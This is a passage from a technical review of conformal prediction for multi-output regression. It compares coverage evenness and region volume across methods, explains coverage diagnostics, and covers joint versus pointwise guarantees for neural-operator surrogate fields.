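No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution, so researchers often study a weaker property. Dheur and colleagues define asymptotic conditional coverage as reaching the target coverage rate at every input when the base model is perfect and the calibration set is unlimited. Although real models are imperfect, this property shows whether the conformal step would make a perfect model's coverage uneven across inputs.

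L-CP, which scores an output by the length of its latent vector in a normalizing flow, has this property. To prove it, let F be the distribution function of the length of a standard Gaussian vector Z, and let q be the threshold. If the flow is exact, the latent vector of the true output is standard Gaussian for every input x. Therefore

P(true output lies in the region | input = x) = P(‖Z‖ ≤ q) = F(q).

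The right-hand side does not depend on x, so averaging over inputs also gives F(q) as the marginal coverage. With unlimited calibration data, q makes marginal coverage equal 1−α. Hence F(q) = 1−α, and every input has exactly the target coverage.

The proof works for any score that has the same distribution for every input. C-HDR and C-PCP replace a score with its rank among the scores expected under the model's predicted distribution for that input. If the model is perfect, this rank is uniform between 0 and 1 for every input. Both methods estimate the rank from random samples, so the number of samples also has to grow without limit. The M-CP score has the same distribution for every input only in the special cases described earlier, such as independent outputs.

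DR-CP does not give even coverage across inputs, because the density at the true output depends on how uncertain the input is. In the example above, that density is 1 for easy inputs and 0.01 for hard ones. PCP, HD-PCP and ST-DQR also lack it, because the total volume of their balls has a fixed upper limit. For instance, 100 balls of radius 0.1 have a total area of at most 3.14, so they can cover only about 3% of a hard input's outputs.

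Laplante proves the converse for independent examples from one distribution. If a split conformal method covers all inputs equally at every error rate and calibration set size, its score must be pivotal, meaning that it has the same distribution for every input.

### A simulation with a clear winner on coverage

Dheur and colleagues compared the methods on the simulated arc of outputs described earlier. The size of the arc varies about fourfold with the input, so the output is much more uncertain for some inputs than for others. The target coverage was 80%, and all nine methods had marginal coverage between 80% and 82%. Worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage in any slice of the input space that contains at least a fifth of the data. The cluster error is based on squared differences between coverage and target in groups of similar inputs, multiplied by 100.

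| Method | Median area | Worst-slab coverage | Cluster error |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-HDR | 6.80 | 0.798 | 0.064 |
| DR-CP | 7.03 | 0.710 | 0.613 |
| HD-PCP | 7.44 | 0.758 | 0.287 |
| L-CP | 8.24 | 0.811 | 0.054 |
| M-CP box | 8.47 | 0.803 | 0.110 |
| C-PCP | 9.14 | 0.822 | 0.046 |
| PCP | 9.16 | 0.713 | 0.668 |

C-HDR had a smaller median area and more even coverage than DR-CP, so more even coverage does not always require a larger median area. The theoretical conflict is between even coverage and mean area, which the table doesn't report. The order of the medians also reversed in a second run on the same process, with 6.83 for DR-CP and 6.97 for C-HDR, but DR-CP's worst-slab coverage was still much lower, at 0.697 compared with 0.815.

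C-PCP and PCP had almost the same median area, but C-PCP's coverage was far more even across inputs. Both methods place balls around samples, so most of the improvement comes from letting the radius vary with the input.

The ranking was similar on the 13 tabular datasets. C-PCP, L-CP and C-HDR had the most even coverage on most datasets, the boxes came next, and DR-CP and the other three ball-based methods came last. The order was similar with the other two base models. In a taxi example, C-HDR gave the smallest region for a trip with a fairly predictable destination, while DR-CP gave the smallest for a trip with a much less predictable one.

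### Measuring coverage for groups of inputs

With real data, researchers usually have only one output for each input, so they cannot measure how often the region for a given input contains the output. They have to pool similar inputs, and the coverage estimate depends on how they pool them.

Worst-slab coverage, which Cauchois and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures coverage on inputs that lie between two parallel planes. For a direction v and limits a and b, the slab contains all inputs x with a ≤ vᵀx ≤ b. The evaluator tries many random directions and limits, discards slabs with too few test points, and reports the lowest coverage found.

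Worst-slab coverage tends to be too low because it is the lowest of many noisy estimates. In a slab with 150 test points and a true coverage of 90%, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points, so some slabs will fall well below 90% by chance. Dheur and colleagues reduce this bias by choosing the worst slab on one half of the test set and measuring its coverage on the other. This is why C-PCP's worst-slab coverage in the table, 0.822, can be higher than its overall coverage of 0.808.

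The coverage gap is the average absolute difference between the target coverage and the coverage within each cluster of inputs. The clusters usually come from k-means. Small clusters produce a gap even when the true coverage in each one equals the target. For example, with 100 test points per cluster and a target of 90%, chance alone gives an average gap of about 2.4 percentage points. Larger clusters reduce this noise but may mix easy and hard inputs, whose coverage errors then cancel.

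Other groupings can mislead too. Grouping inputs by region size cannot reveal uneven coverage if all regions have the same size. Grouping by the true output can make valid intervals look faulty, because a valid 90% interval for a Gaussian output is meant to exclude all the most extreme values.

### Training a classifier to predict misses

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) treats checking coverage across inputs as a classification problem. Let Z be 1 if the region contains the true output and 0 otherwise. If coverage is 90% for every input, the input doesn't help predict Z, and no classifier can do better on average than a constant forecast of 90%. If a classifier does better on average, coverage differs from 90% for some inputs. The classifier's advantage over the constant forecast is called the excess risk of the target coverage,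 or ERT.

Let c be the target coverage, p(x) the true coverage for input x, and h(x) the classifier's estimate of it. For squared error, the advantage is

E[(c − Z)²] − E[(h(X) − Z)²] = E[(p(X) − c)²] − E[(h(X) − p(X))²].

This holds because the expected squared error of any forecast is its squared distance from p(x) plus p(x)(1 − p(x)), and the second term cancels. A perfect classifier therefore gives the mean squared coverage error, and a worse one gives a lower figure, so the method can overestimate the error only through sampling noise.

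Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues recommend a version for absolute errors,

E[sign(h(X) − c) · (Z − c)].

This measure equals the average absolute coverage error if the classifier correctly predicts whether each input's coverage is above or below the target. The classifier doesn't need to predict the exact probability, so less data is required. In the opening example, coverage is 100% for easy inputs and 80% for hard ones when average volume is smallest. A classifier that can tell the two types apart gives ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.1, an average error of ten percentage points. The measure can also be split into over-coverage and under-coverage, which contribute 0.05 each here.

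The evaluator trains the classifier on four fifths of the test data, evaluates it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every example has been used for evaluation. A classifier evaluated on its own training examples could memorize the misses and appear to predict them.

The following simulation had one output and eight input variables, only the first of which affected the spread of the output. One set of intervals had the same width at every input point, and the other used the exact conditional quantiles. The target coverage was 90%, and there were 1,500 test points.

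| Measure | Constant-width intervals | Exact intervals |
|---|---|---|
| True average coverage error | 0.098 | 0 |
| ERT, absolute version | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| Coverage gap over clusters | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 |

Only the ERT clearly separated the two cases. The clusters were based on all eight inputs, so they mixed easy and hard examples. Worst-slab coverage suggested a serious problem even for the exact intervals, and it still performed poorly with 50,000 test points.

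The ERT's weakness is that it depends on the classifier, so a low ERT can mean either that coverage is even or that the classifier was too weak to detect the errors. On eight real datasets, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues compared each classifier's estimate with the largest absolute ERT obtained with any classifier. LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, reached 69% of that maximum on average, and the cluster-based approach reached 34%.

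### The trade-off on real datasets

The same study used the ERT to compare conformal methods at 90% coverage on 12 datasets, half of them with several outputs. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues conclude that more even coverage often comes with larger regions. They cite C-PCP as a method with even coverage but large regions, and the minimum-volume norm balls as one with small regions but uneven coverage.

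The table shows three methods on the datasets with several outputs. Each cell gives the estimated average coverage error in percentage points, followed by the root volume.

| Dataset | Outputs | DR-CP | C-HDR | Ellipsoid, predicted covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 2 | 6.4 / 1.04 | 5.0 / 1.15 | 5.3 / 1.01 |
| Bias | 2 | 4.5 / 1.39 | 4.6 / 1.58 | 4.3 / 1.25 |
| CASP | 2 | 4.7 / 1.21 | 4.4 / 1.11 | 5.4 / 1.42 |
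| Taxi | 2 | 1.5 / 2.26 | 1.4 / 2.56 | 0.7 / 3.32 |
| rf1 | 8 | 10.5 / 0.37 | 7.9 / 0.39 | 7.4 / 0.31 |
| rf2 | 8 | 9.2 / 0.34 | 7.7 / 0.35 | 8.3 / 0.38 |

C-HDR's coverage was clearly more even than DR-CP's on House, rf1 and rf2, with an average error 1.5 to 2.7 points lower, but its regions had roughly 20% to 50% more volume. On the other three datasets, the difference in evenness was small compared with the variation between runs, and C-HDR's figures for Bias seem to come from a single run.

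The ellipsoid had a smaller volume and more even coverage than DR-CP on House, Bias and rf1. On rf1, DR-CP's region had about four times the ellipsoid's volume. The trade-off is therefore strict only when the predicted distribution is correct and the regions already make the best possible use of it. In practice, a better model or a more suitable shape can reduce volume and make coverage more even.

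These results also compare density level sets with ellipsoids that use a predicted covariance, which the experiments in the previous section did not. The ellipsoids had the smaller root volume on House, Bias and rf1, and the level sets did on the other three datasets. Part of the difference may come from how well each method's model fitted the data.

C-PCP's average results need particular care because its error can vary widely between runs. It had the lowest coverage error on House, at 4.4 points. On the taxi data its error averaged 12.3 points with a standard deviation of 14.9 between runs, so some runs must have had errors far above the average.

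Aiming for even coverage can also make region sizes less predictable. *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026) measures this as the variance in average region size across calibration sets. It describes the problem as particularly pronounced for methods that aim for conditional coverage. Two teams with the same network but different calibration samples could therefore get regions of noticeably different sizes.

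### Correcting an existing score

Uneven coverage may be correctable without replacing the method. Laplante proposes a correction called PIT-CP, which makes any score approximately pivotal. PIT stands for probability integral transform, which converts a random number into its percentile.

1. Compute the original score s(x, y) for each example in a training sample separate from the calibration set.
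2. Train a model to predict the distribution of this score for each input. Let F̂(· | x) be its distribution function.
3. Replace every score s(x, y) with F̂(s(x, y) | x), its predicted percentile for that input.
4. Calibrate the new score in the usual way.

If the calibrated threshold is 0.92, the region for each input contains all outputs whose original score is at most the 92nd percentile predicted for that input. The region keeps its shape, such as a disc or a box, but its size now varies with the input. The same fitted model works for every coverage level.

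C-HDR applies this idea to the density score, using the base model's predicted distribution to find the percentile. PIT-CP can learn the distribution of the score directly, which is a one-dimensional problem however many outputs there are, so anyone with an accurate point predictor does not need to train a generative model of all the outputs.

The correction can reduce the average volume. In the earlier example of inner-city and suburban taxi trips, discs of one size for all trips must each cover 91 square kilometres to reach 90% marginal coverage. These discs contain almost every inner-city drop-off but only 80% of suburban ones. An exact correction gives the same discs as C-HDR, which contain 90% of drop-offs for each type of trip and average 72.3 square kilometres.

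Laplante also bounds the remaining error. The bound uses the largest difference, at each input, between the true and fitted distribution functions of the score. Coverage at that input differs from the marginal coverage by at most this difference plus its average over all inputs. If every fitted function is within 0.02 of the true one, coverage at every input is within four percentage points of the marginal coverage. The average appears in the bound because all inputs share one threshold, so a poor fit at some inputs also affects coverage at the others.

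These distributions are harder to fit when there are more inputs. Under one set of smoothness assumptions, the guaranteed error shrinks at best in proportion to N^(−1/(p+2)), where N is the number of training examples and p is the number of inputs. Halving this error takes eight times as many examples with one input, but about eight million times as many with 21. This is a worst-case rate, and a neural network may do much better if the score depends on only a few features of the input.

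In a simulation with one input and one output, the noise level varied more than tenfold. Correcting the score with a normalizing flow trained on 5,000 examples reduced the average coverage error about sevenfold. Most of the improvement came from the first 1,000 examples. Laplante also applied the correction to a robot arm with 21 inputs and seven outputs, using boxes scaled to the typical error in each output. Laplante reports that the correction matched or outperformed many existing methods across the datasets tested.

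### Choosing between the two aims

The case for a small average volume is strongest when one organization pays for all the regions. Suppose a rescue service pays for every square kilometre it searches and wants to find as many people as possible. With the two input types from the opening example, the service would find 90% of people under even coverage, at an average area of 45.45. For the same average area, it could search all of each easy region and 89.9% of each hard one, and find 94.95%.

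A method can pursue both aims. Zhang and colleagues minimize average volume, and the individualized version of their transport method also aims for conditional coverage.

Even coverage across inputs matters more when each prediction supports a separate decision. A patient whose case is hard to predict does not benefit from excess coverage in easier cases. If the stated error rate is 10% but the region misses 20% of the time for such patients, the doctor will be overconfident in the cases that need the most care. A large region would at least show the doctor that the prediction is uncertain.

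Even coverage also protects against a change in the mix of inputs. If the share of hard inputs in the opening example rises from 50% to 80%, the regions with the smallest average volume cover only 84% of outputs, while the regions with even coverage still cover 90%. This matters to engineers who use a surrogate model to search for better designs, because the search may concentrate on unusual inputs. The protection holds only if the distribution of outputs for each input stays the same and coverage was even for the inputs that have become more common.

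Some methods let the user choose how to balance region size against conditional coverage. *A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction with Optimal Trade-offs Between Size* (2025) introduces a training loss with a parameter that sets this balance. Ordinary calibration can then guarantee marginal coverage. Targeting a fixed coverage for each input also requires estimating conditional probabilities, so that coverage is only approximate.

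Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues note that uniform coverage may be neither necessary nor desirable, and extend the ERT to a target 1 − α(x) that varies with the input. For example, a hospital could require 99% coverage for patients whom a wrong dose would harm and accept 80% for the rest. The classifier would then have to beat a forecast of 99% or 80%, depending on the patient, instead of a constant 90%.

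## How dimension, coverage level and calibration data set the size

A hospital that asks for 99% coverage instead of 90% gets larger regions, and the increase depends heavily on the number of outputs. Suppose a network predicts d outputs with Gaussian errors and a known covariance matrix. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the true output then has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Let χ²(p) be the value that this squared distance stays below with probability p. The ellipsoid with coverage p has radius √χ²(p), and its volume is proportional to the d-th power of the radius, so

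V(99%) / V(90%) = (χ²(0.99) / χ²(0.90))^(d/2).

With two outputs, χ²(p) = −2 ln(1−p), and the ratio is ln 0.01 / ln 0.1, which is exactly 2.

| Outputs | χ²(0.90) | χ²(0.99) | Ratio of volumes | Ratio of root volumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 9.21 | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 13.36 | 20.09 | 5.1 | 1.23 |
| 16 | 23.54 | 32.00 | 12 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 118.50 | 135.81 | 910 | 1.07 |

In every row the radius grows by 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations. This is a smaller relative increase when there are more outputs, because the radius is larger to begin with, but it widens the region in every dimension. With 100 outputs, a region 7% wider has about 900 times the volume.

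With two Gaussian outputs, raising coverage from 85% to 98% multiplies the region's area by 2.1. With real errors, the increase can be smaller or larger. Lützow and colleagues fitted ellipses at both levels to two datasets with two outputs. The area grew 1.5-fold for forecasts of a vehicle's position, whose errors cluster around three points, and 4.5-fold for CASP, a protein dataset with a few very large errors.

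### Confidence in a single calibration set

The usual threshold reaches the target coverage only on average over calibration sets. In the same experiments, between 43% and 51% of the split conformal runs ended with coverage below the target. A high-confidence guarantee limits how often this happens:

P(coverage ≥ 1−ε) ≥ 1−β.

The probability is over the draw of the calibration set, ε is the permitted error rate, and β is the share of calibration sets for which the error rate may exceed ε. This guarantee requires independent examples, while the guarantee on average coverage requires only exchangeable ones.

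To obtain it, the user discards fewer of the large calibration scores. Suppose the user discards the ρ largest of n scores and takes the next one as the threshold. Coverage falls below 1−ε exactly when at most ρ of the scores lie above the true (1−ε) quantile. For continuous scores, each one does so with probability ε, so the condition is

Σ C(n, j) ε^j (1−ε)^(n−j) ≤ β, with j running from 0 to ρ.

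With 2,000 calibration examples and ε = 0.05, a guarantee of 95% coverage on average over calibration sets allows the threshold to exclude the 99 largest scores. If the probability that a calibration set gives coverage below 95% must be at most β = 10⁻⁶, the threshold can exclude only 56, and mean coverage rises from 95% to about 97.2%. For Gaussian errors, this increases the region's volume by about 19% with two outputs and 84% with 16.

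High confidence also requires a larger minimum sample. Even if the user discards nothing, (1−ε)^n must not exceed β. At 95% coverage and β = 10⁻⁶, this requires at least 270 examples, compared with 19 for a finite threshold under the average guarantee.

### Fitting the shape and the threshold together

A full covariance matrix for d outputs has d(d+1)/2 parameters: 3 for two outputs, 136 for 16 and 5,050 for 100. Using some of the calibration examples to estimate these parameters leaves fewer for setting the threshold, and a high-confidence guarantee then requires a more conservative threshold.

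Multi-variable conformal prediction, the method of Lützow and colleagues, uses every calibration example for both purposes. It relies on scenario optimization, a theory from control engineering about decisions that must satisfy randomly sampled constraints. Here each calibration example is a constraint, because the region must contain its output.

1. Choose a family of regions with n_q adjustable parameters and a cost to minimize, such as the logarithm of the volume. For an ellipsoid centred on the prediction, n_q = d(d+1)/2.
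2. Find the cheapest region that contains all n calibration outputs.
3. Remove the support examples, meaning those whose removal would change the solution. If there are fewer than n_q of them, remove others as well, so that exactly n_q examples go.
4. Fit the region again to the remaining examples, and repeat the removal ρ times in total.

Both the cost and the set of parameters that satisfy each constraint must be convex. Under some further regularity conditions, the probability that the region misses a new output is on average at most

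n_q(ρ+1) / (n+1).

The case without removals shows where this comes from. If the region fitted to the first n examples misses the new output, refitting with the new example included changes the solution, so the new example is a support example of the problem with all n+1 examples. A convex problem with n_q parameters has at most n_q support examples. By exchangeability, the new example is one of them with probability at most n_q/(n+1), which therefore also bounds the probability of a miss.

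With one parameter, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction. The smallest threshold that covers all remaining examples is their largest score, and each round removes the example with that score.

The bound also gives the smallest usable calibration set. With ρ = 0, n+1 must be at least n_q/α. A full ellipsoid with 16 outputs has 136 parameters, so at α = 0.1 it needs at least 1,359 examples. A guarantee with β = 10⁻⁶ raises the minimum to about 1,960. A box has 16 parameters and needs 159 examples for the average guarantee, the same number as the Bonferroni correction.

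Lützow and colleagues prove that, when errors are continuously distributed, the joint method's box always lies within the Bonferroni box for the same average coverage target. Bonferroni discards the ρ largest errors for each output separately, so it can discard the same example for several outputs. The joint method removes ρ·d different examples, so it can shrink the box further.

### The vehicle experiment

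Lützow and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of a simulated vehicle's position at an intersection, where it turns left, turns right or drives straight. The base model was a simple formula that extrapolates the vehicle's recent speed and turn rate, not a neural network. Each of 500 runs used 2,000 new calibration examples and 10,000 test examples, with a 95% target and β = 10⁻⁶. For forecasts three seconds (30 time steps) ahead, the ellipses had the following mean areas.

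| Use of the 2,000 examples | High confidence | Average guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| All for shape and threshold together | 5.64 | 5.08 |
| Half for the shape, half for the threshold | 6.82 | 5.85 |
| Three quarters for the shape, one quarter for the threshold | 7.55 | – |

Under the high-confidence guarantee, the joint method's ellipse was 17% smaller than the even split's. The joint method minimized the area directly, while the split methods used the covariance of the residuals, and this difference probably explains most of the gain. Avoiding the split probably explains less, because a thousand examples are plenty for estimating three parameters, and the joint ellipse was still 13% smaller under the average guarantee, where the even split has no penalty in mean coverage. An even split with a minimum-area ellipse would have been a fairer comparison.

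Avoiding the split matters more when few examples are available to set the threshold. When β fell from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁹, the joint ellipse grew by 13%, from 5.20 to 5.89, while the ellipse that used only 500 examples to set its threshold grew by 58%, from 6.16 to 9.74.

The choice of shape had a larger effect than either. A union of three ellipses, one for each cluster of errors, had a mean area of 2.76 when fitted jointly and 2.79 with an even split. Fitting the union is not a convex problem, so it needs a version of the method that penalizes uncovered examples instead of removing them. That version has a high-confidence guarantee if the user fixes a list of penalties in advance. The experiments used adaptively chosen penalties, so the guarantee does not apply, although coverage met the target in every run. The joint fit typically took 26 to 59 seconds, and the even split took less than 0.01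 seconds.

### More outputs make the joint fit conservative

The joint method loses its advantage as the number of outputs grows. Lützow and colleagues trained a small neural network on the scm20d supply-chain data and fitted ellipsoids to between two and eight of the data set's 16 outputs, again with 2,000 calibration examples, a 95% coverage target and β = 10⁻⁶.

| Outputs | Parameters | Removal rounds | Mean coverage |
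|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 18 | 97.3% |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 6 | 21 | 1 | 98.8% |
| 8 | 36 | 0 | 99.2% |

With two outputs, the joint ellipse was the smallest region, with an area of 0.091 compared with 0.111 for an even split. With four or more outputs, the even split gave the smallest regions. With six, the joint ellipsoid had more than two and a half times the volume of the even-split region.

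The bound counts n_q examples as removed in every round, even if fewer of them determine the ellipsoid. When fewer do, the method removes other examples to reach n_q. The final region may still contain these examples, in which case removing them has no benefit. With two outputs, 92% of the removed examples ended up outside the final region, but with six outputs only 53% did. Lützow and colleagues stopped at eight outputs because ten would require 55 parameters, and 2,000 examples are too few to allow any removals with that many parameters.

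A user with 16 outputs and a few thousand calibration examples is therefore better off with a split, or with a shape estimated from training residuals. A family with fewer parameters, such as one variance per output plus a few shared factors, could also help, but the study did not test one.

### Full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction uses the same examples to train the model and calibrate the region, so it needs no data split. For a new input, it adds a candidate output z to the labelled data, retrains the model on all n+1 examples and computes their scores. It keeps z if its score is among the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉ smallest. When z is the true output, the procedure treats all n+1 examples alike, so the usual coverage proof applies.

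Retraining the network for every candidate output is difficult because there are so many candidates. A grid with 20 values per output requires 400 retrainings for two outputs and about 6.6 × 10²⁰ for 16, and the user must repeat them for every new input. Ndiaye's assignment method avoids retraining by keeping the network fixed, but it then needs calibration examples that were not used to train it.

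For some models, one fit is enough. Johnstone and Ndiaye (2022), in *Exact and Approximate Conformal Inference for Multi-Output Regression*, study models whose predictions are linear functions of the training outputs, such as ridge regression. Each residual then changes linearly with the candidate. If the score is a Mahalanobis distance, then for each training example, the candidates that score lower than that example form an ellipsoid.

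Johnstone and Ndiaye's unionCP method returns the union of the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉ smallest ellipsoids. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, that is 90 of the 99. An output outside all 90 can lie in at most nine ellipsoids, so its score must be among the ten highest of 100. This happens with probability at most 10%, so the union has at least 90% coverage. The union can be larger than the exact region, and Johnstone and Ndiaye do not report its volume.

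For neural networks and other nonlinear models, the rootCP method starts at the model's prediction, searches for the region's boundary along chosen directions, and fits an ellipse or a convex hull to the boundary points. Each step of the search requires retraining the model. With 32 directions, two boundary points per direction and ten steps per point, a single new input requires training the model 640 times. The experiments used at most about 500 examples per dataset. The fitted shape can also miss parts of the true region, and how much this can reduce coverage is an open question.

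#### Bounding the effect of one example

Another approach is to train once and bound how far any single added example could move the predictions. Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille (2026), in *Approximate full-conformal multi-task regression with reproducing kernels*, do this for kernel regression with a penalty of strength λ on complicated functions. The bound is proportional to 1/(λ(n+1)). They enlarge the radius of a Mahalanobis ellipsoid to allow for the largest possible change, so the ellipsoid contains the entire full conformal region and keeps that region's coverage guarantee. This also works when they estimate the covariance from the training data.

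In simulations with two outputs and 500 examples, the ellipsoids were slightly smaller on average and varied much less in volume than those from a split into 375 training and 125 calibration examples. The split took a third to a half of the computing time.

The enlargement matters more when there are many outputs, because a small increase in the radius then adds a lot of volume. Razafindrakoto and colleagues prove that the excess volume can tend to zero as the number of outputs grows, if the outputs are closely enough related. But the total volume can also tend to zero, so the result does not show that the excess stays small relative to the total.

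#### An approximation for neural networks

The stability bound relies on a convex training problem, which a neural network does not have. Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, instead estimate the effect of retraining. They train the network once, treat it as linear in its parameters near the solution, and calculate how the parameters would shift if the candidate joined the training set. The candidate's residual becomes approximately

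(y − f(x)) / (1 + h),

where h measures how strongly one example at x can pull the prediction towards itself. If h = 0.25, retraining would remove a fifth of the residual. The other residuals also change linearly with y, so the method can find the interval without a grid, as in ridge regression.

The intervals were often shorter than split conformal ones in tests on standard regression and on locating objects with bounding boxes. They reached the target coverage in most cases, but the approximation does not guarantee it exactly. The derivation handles one output at a time, so a joint region for several outputs would need a further step, such as a Bonferroni correction.

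If a very flexible network fits every candidate output perfectly when retrained, all the scores are zero and full conformal prediction returns the whole output space. Split conformal prediction avoids this problem because the network never trains on the calibration examples.

### What theory proves about the smallest region

No method that guarantees coverage for every distribution can also come close to the smallest possible volume on all of them. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025) prove this for a single output without inputs in *Volume Optimality in Conformal Prediction with Structured Prediction Sets*. For any valid method and any coverage level between its target and 100%, there is a distribution on which the method's expected volume is at least that of the smallest set with that higher coverage.

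For example, suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is cut into a billion equal slivers and the output is spread evenly over a random million of them. A sample of 100 points will almost certainly have no two points in the same sliver, so it looks like a sample from the whole interval. If the output were spread evenly over the whole interval, a method with 90% coverage would have to return a set with an expected length of at least 0.9. It will return much the same set for the slivers, although the smallest set with 90% coverage there has a total length of only 0.0009.

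Conformal regions can be optimal for a distribution that the user specifies in advance. According to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Hoff (2023) derived the best score for this purpose from the posterior predictive density, which is a Bayesian model's density for the next output given the data. Hoff showed that this score is optimal among conformal methods, but not among all valid methods. The 2026 paper proves a finite-sample optimality result about conformal prediction itself. If the specified distribution is wrong, the region remains valid but may be large.

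#### Competing with a limited family of shapes

A guarantee for every distribution is also possible if the region is compared with the smallest one in a limited family. For one output, Gao and colleagues use unions of k intervals. Their algorithm searches the sorted data for the shortest union, then calibrates it on separate data. With high probability, the result is at most as long as the shortest union of k intervals at a slightly higher coverage level. For a fixed k, the difference in coverage level shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n).

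Le Bars and Humbert (2025), in *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression*, bound how much longer ordinary split conformal intervals can be than the shortest interval one could choose knowing the distribution. They also propose training the base model to produce short intervals.

For d outputs, *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm that returns an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's root volume is larger, by a fraction of order about 1/√d, than that of the smallest ball whose coverage is higher by γ. The algorithm needs on the order of d²/γ² examples, whereas the number needed to estimate a general density grows exponentially with d. Even so, if the constants were 1, 16 outputs and γ = 0.02 would call for 640,000 examples.

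The guarantee is also much weaker for volume than for root volume. If the root volume is guaranteed to be within a fraction 1/√d of the best for d outputs, it can be up to 25% larger than the best with 16 outputs, which allows a volume about 36 times the best (1.25¹⁶). With 100 outputs, the root volume can be up to 10% larger, which allows a volume about 14,000 times the best.

The computation is easier when the algorithm is allowed to return an ellipsoid. Gao and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm that must return a ball can come this close to the best ball for every distribution.

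These high-dimensional results consider only outputs, not inputs. A user can apply them to a network's residuals, but the region then has the same shape for every input. If the residuals are strongly correlated, the smallest ball that reaches the coverage level is far larger than the smallest such ellipsoid, so a region close to that ball in size may still be much larger than necessary.

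## Surrogate models with whole fields as outputs: pointwise or joint coverage

Many surrogate models in engineering predict a field, a quantity with a value at every point in space, such as the temperature across a computer chip or the density of plasma in a fusion device. A conventional solver computes the field on a grid from a partial differential equation. On a 64 by 64 grid, the output is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Errors at neighbouring points are usually similar, but a full covariance matrix for the errors would have more than eight million parameters.

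Neural operators are networks that learn to map one function to another, for example a layout of heat sources to the resulting temperature field. The most common type in this literature is the Fourier neural operator (FNO). Each FNO layer splits the field into waves, multiplies the longest waves by learned weights and adds them up again. It also applies a simpler transformation at each point. Because the learned weights apply to waves rather than grid points, the same network can run on a finer grid.

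### The case for pointwise bands

Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction*, calibrate each output cell (one variable at one location and time step) separately. For each cell, they compute the surrogate's error on every calibration field and take the usual conformal threshold from those errors. This gives a band around the predicted field with pointwise coverage, meaning that each cell's interval, considered on its own, contains the true value with at least 90% probability.

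They applied this to outputs ranging from 32 cells to 20.6 million cells. The largest was a weather forecast for the Nordic region, with 17 variables at 238 by 268 grid points and 19 time steps. Calibration took less than four minutes, and average coverage was 91% at a 90% target. Users can calibrate one variable at a time if memory is limited, and they can plot the band's width as a map.

The simplest score, the absolute error, gives each cell a band whose width is the same for every input. This works badly for solar radiation. A forecast for 15 hours ahead can fall in the day or at night, depending on when it starts, so the band stays wide even at night, when radiation is close to zero. Dividing the error by the network's predicted standard deviation gives narrow bands at night. Before calibration, the intervals from these standard deviations covered only 75% of the values in the Nordic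 forecasts.

*Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (Chin, 2026) used a single threshold for a whole temperature field on a 32 by 32 grid. At a 90% target, the band covered 88.9% of test pixels with plain errors and 89.1% with scaled errors. The mean width was 0.019 in both cases. Uncalibrated intervals from an ensemble of five networks covered only 52%.

A pointwise guarantee suits someone who wants tomorrow's temperature in one town, because they need coverage only at that town's grid cell.

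### What pointwise coverage leaves out

On a 64 by 64 grid, a pointwise band at 90% coverage misses about 410 of the 4,096 points per field on average. The guarantee allows about 410 misses in every field, or misses at all 4,096 points in one field out of ten. If errors at different points were independent, a whole field would lie inside the band with probability 0.9⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁸⁷. Real errors vary more smoothly across the grid, but the guarantee still allows every field to leave the band somewhere. Gopakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not provide joint coverage.

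Chin argues that if the upper ends of the 90% intervals are below a battery's safe temperature limit, the true temperature has less than a 10% chance of exceeding it. This is correct for a location chosen in advance but not for the hottest point. Suppose a battery has ten spots that can overheat, and in every run exactly one of them, chosen at random, rises above both its interval and the limit. Each spot's interval fails in 10% of runs, as the guarantee allows, but the battery exceeds the limit in every run.

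An engineer who needs only the field's maximum can calibrate it directly, using the true maximum minus the predicted maximum as the score. Adding the usual threshold to a new predicted maximum gives an upper limit that holds with 90% probability.

Chin also suggests a Bonferroni correction for users who need joint coverage. With 1,024 points, this correction would need at least 10,239 calibration fields to give a finite threshold, but the experiments used 200.

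### Pooling pixels does not multiply the data

Chin computes a single threshold from the 204,800 errors at all 1,024 pixels of the 200 calibration fields. Chin treats these errors as exchangeable because the fields are, but exchangeability of the fields only means that reordering whole fields leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Swapping the error at a pixel beside a heat source in one field with the error at a corner pixel in another can change the joint distribution. The pooled threshold therefore does not guarantee coverage at each location, and the band may miss the true value beside the heat source in most fields.

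Pooling also hides how few independent examples there are. Suppose there are only five calibration fields and, within each field, the error has the same size at every pixel. Pooling gives 5,120 errors and a finite threshold at the 90% level, equal to the largest of the five error sizes. A new field lies inside the band with probability 5/6, or 83%.

A valid guarantee for the average share of missed pixels needs a small correction. It is an application of conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2022. Let Lᵢ(q) be the share of pixels in field i whose error exceeds q. Choose the smallest threshold q̂ for which

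(L₁(q̂) + … + Lₙ(q̂) + 1) / (n+1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the band misses every pixel of the new field. To see why this works, let q* be the smallest threshold at which the average of L over all n+1 fields, including the new one, is at most α. The new field's share is at most 1, so q̂ also satisfies this condition, and q̂ is at least q*. Raising the threshold never makes the band miss more pixels, so Lₙ₊₁(q̂) ≤ Lₙ₊₁(q*). Because q* does not depend on the order of the n+1 fields, exchangeability implies that the expected share missed in the new field at q* equals the expected average over all the fields, which is at most α.

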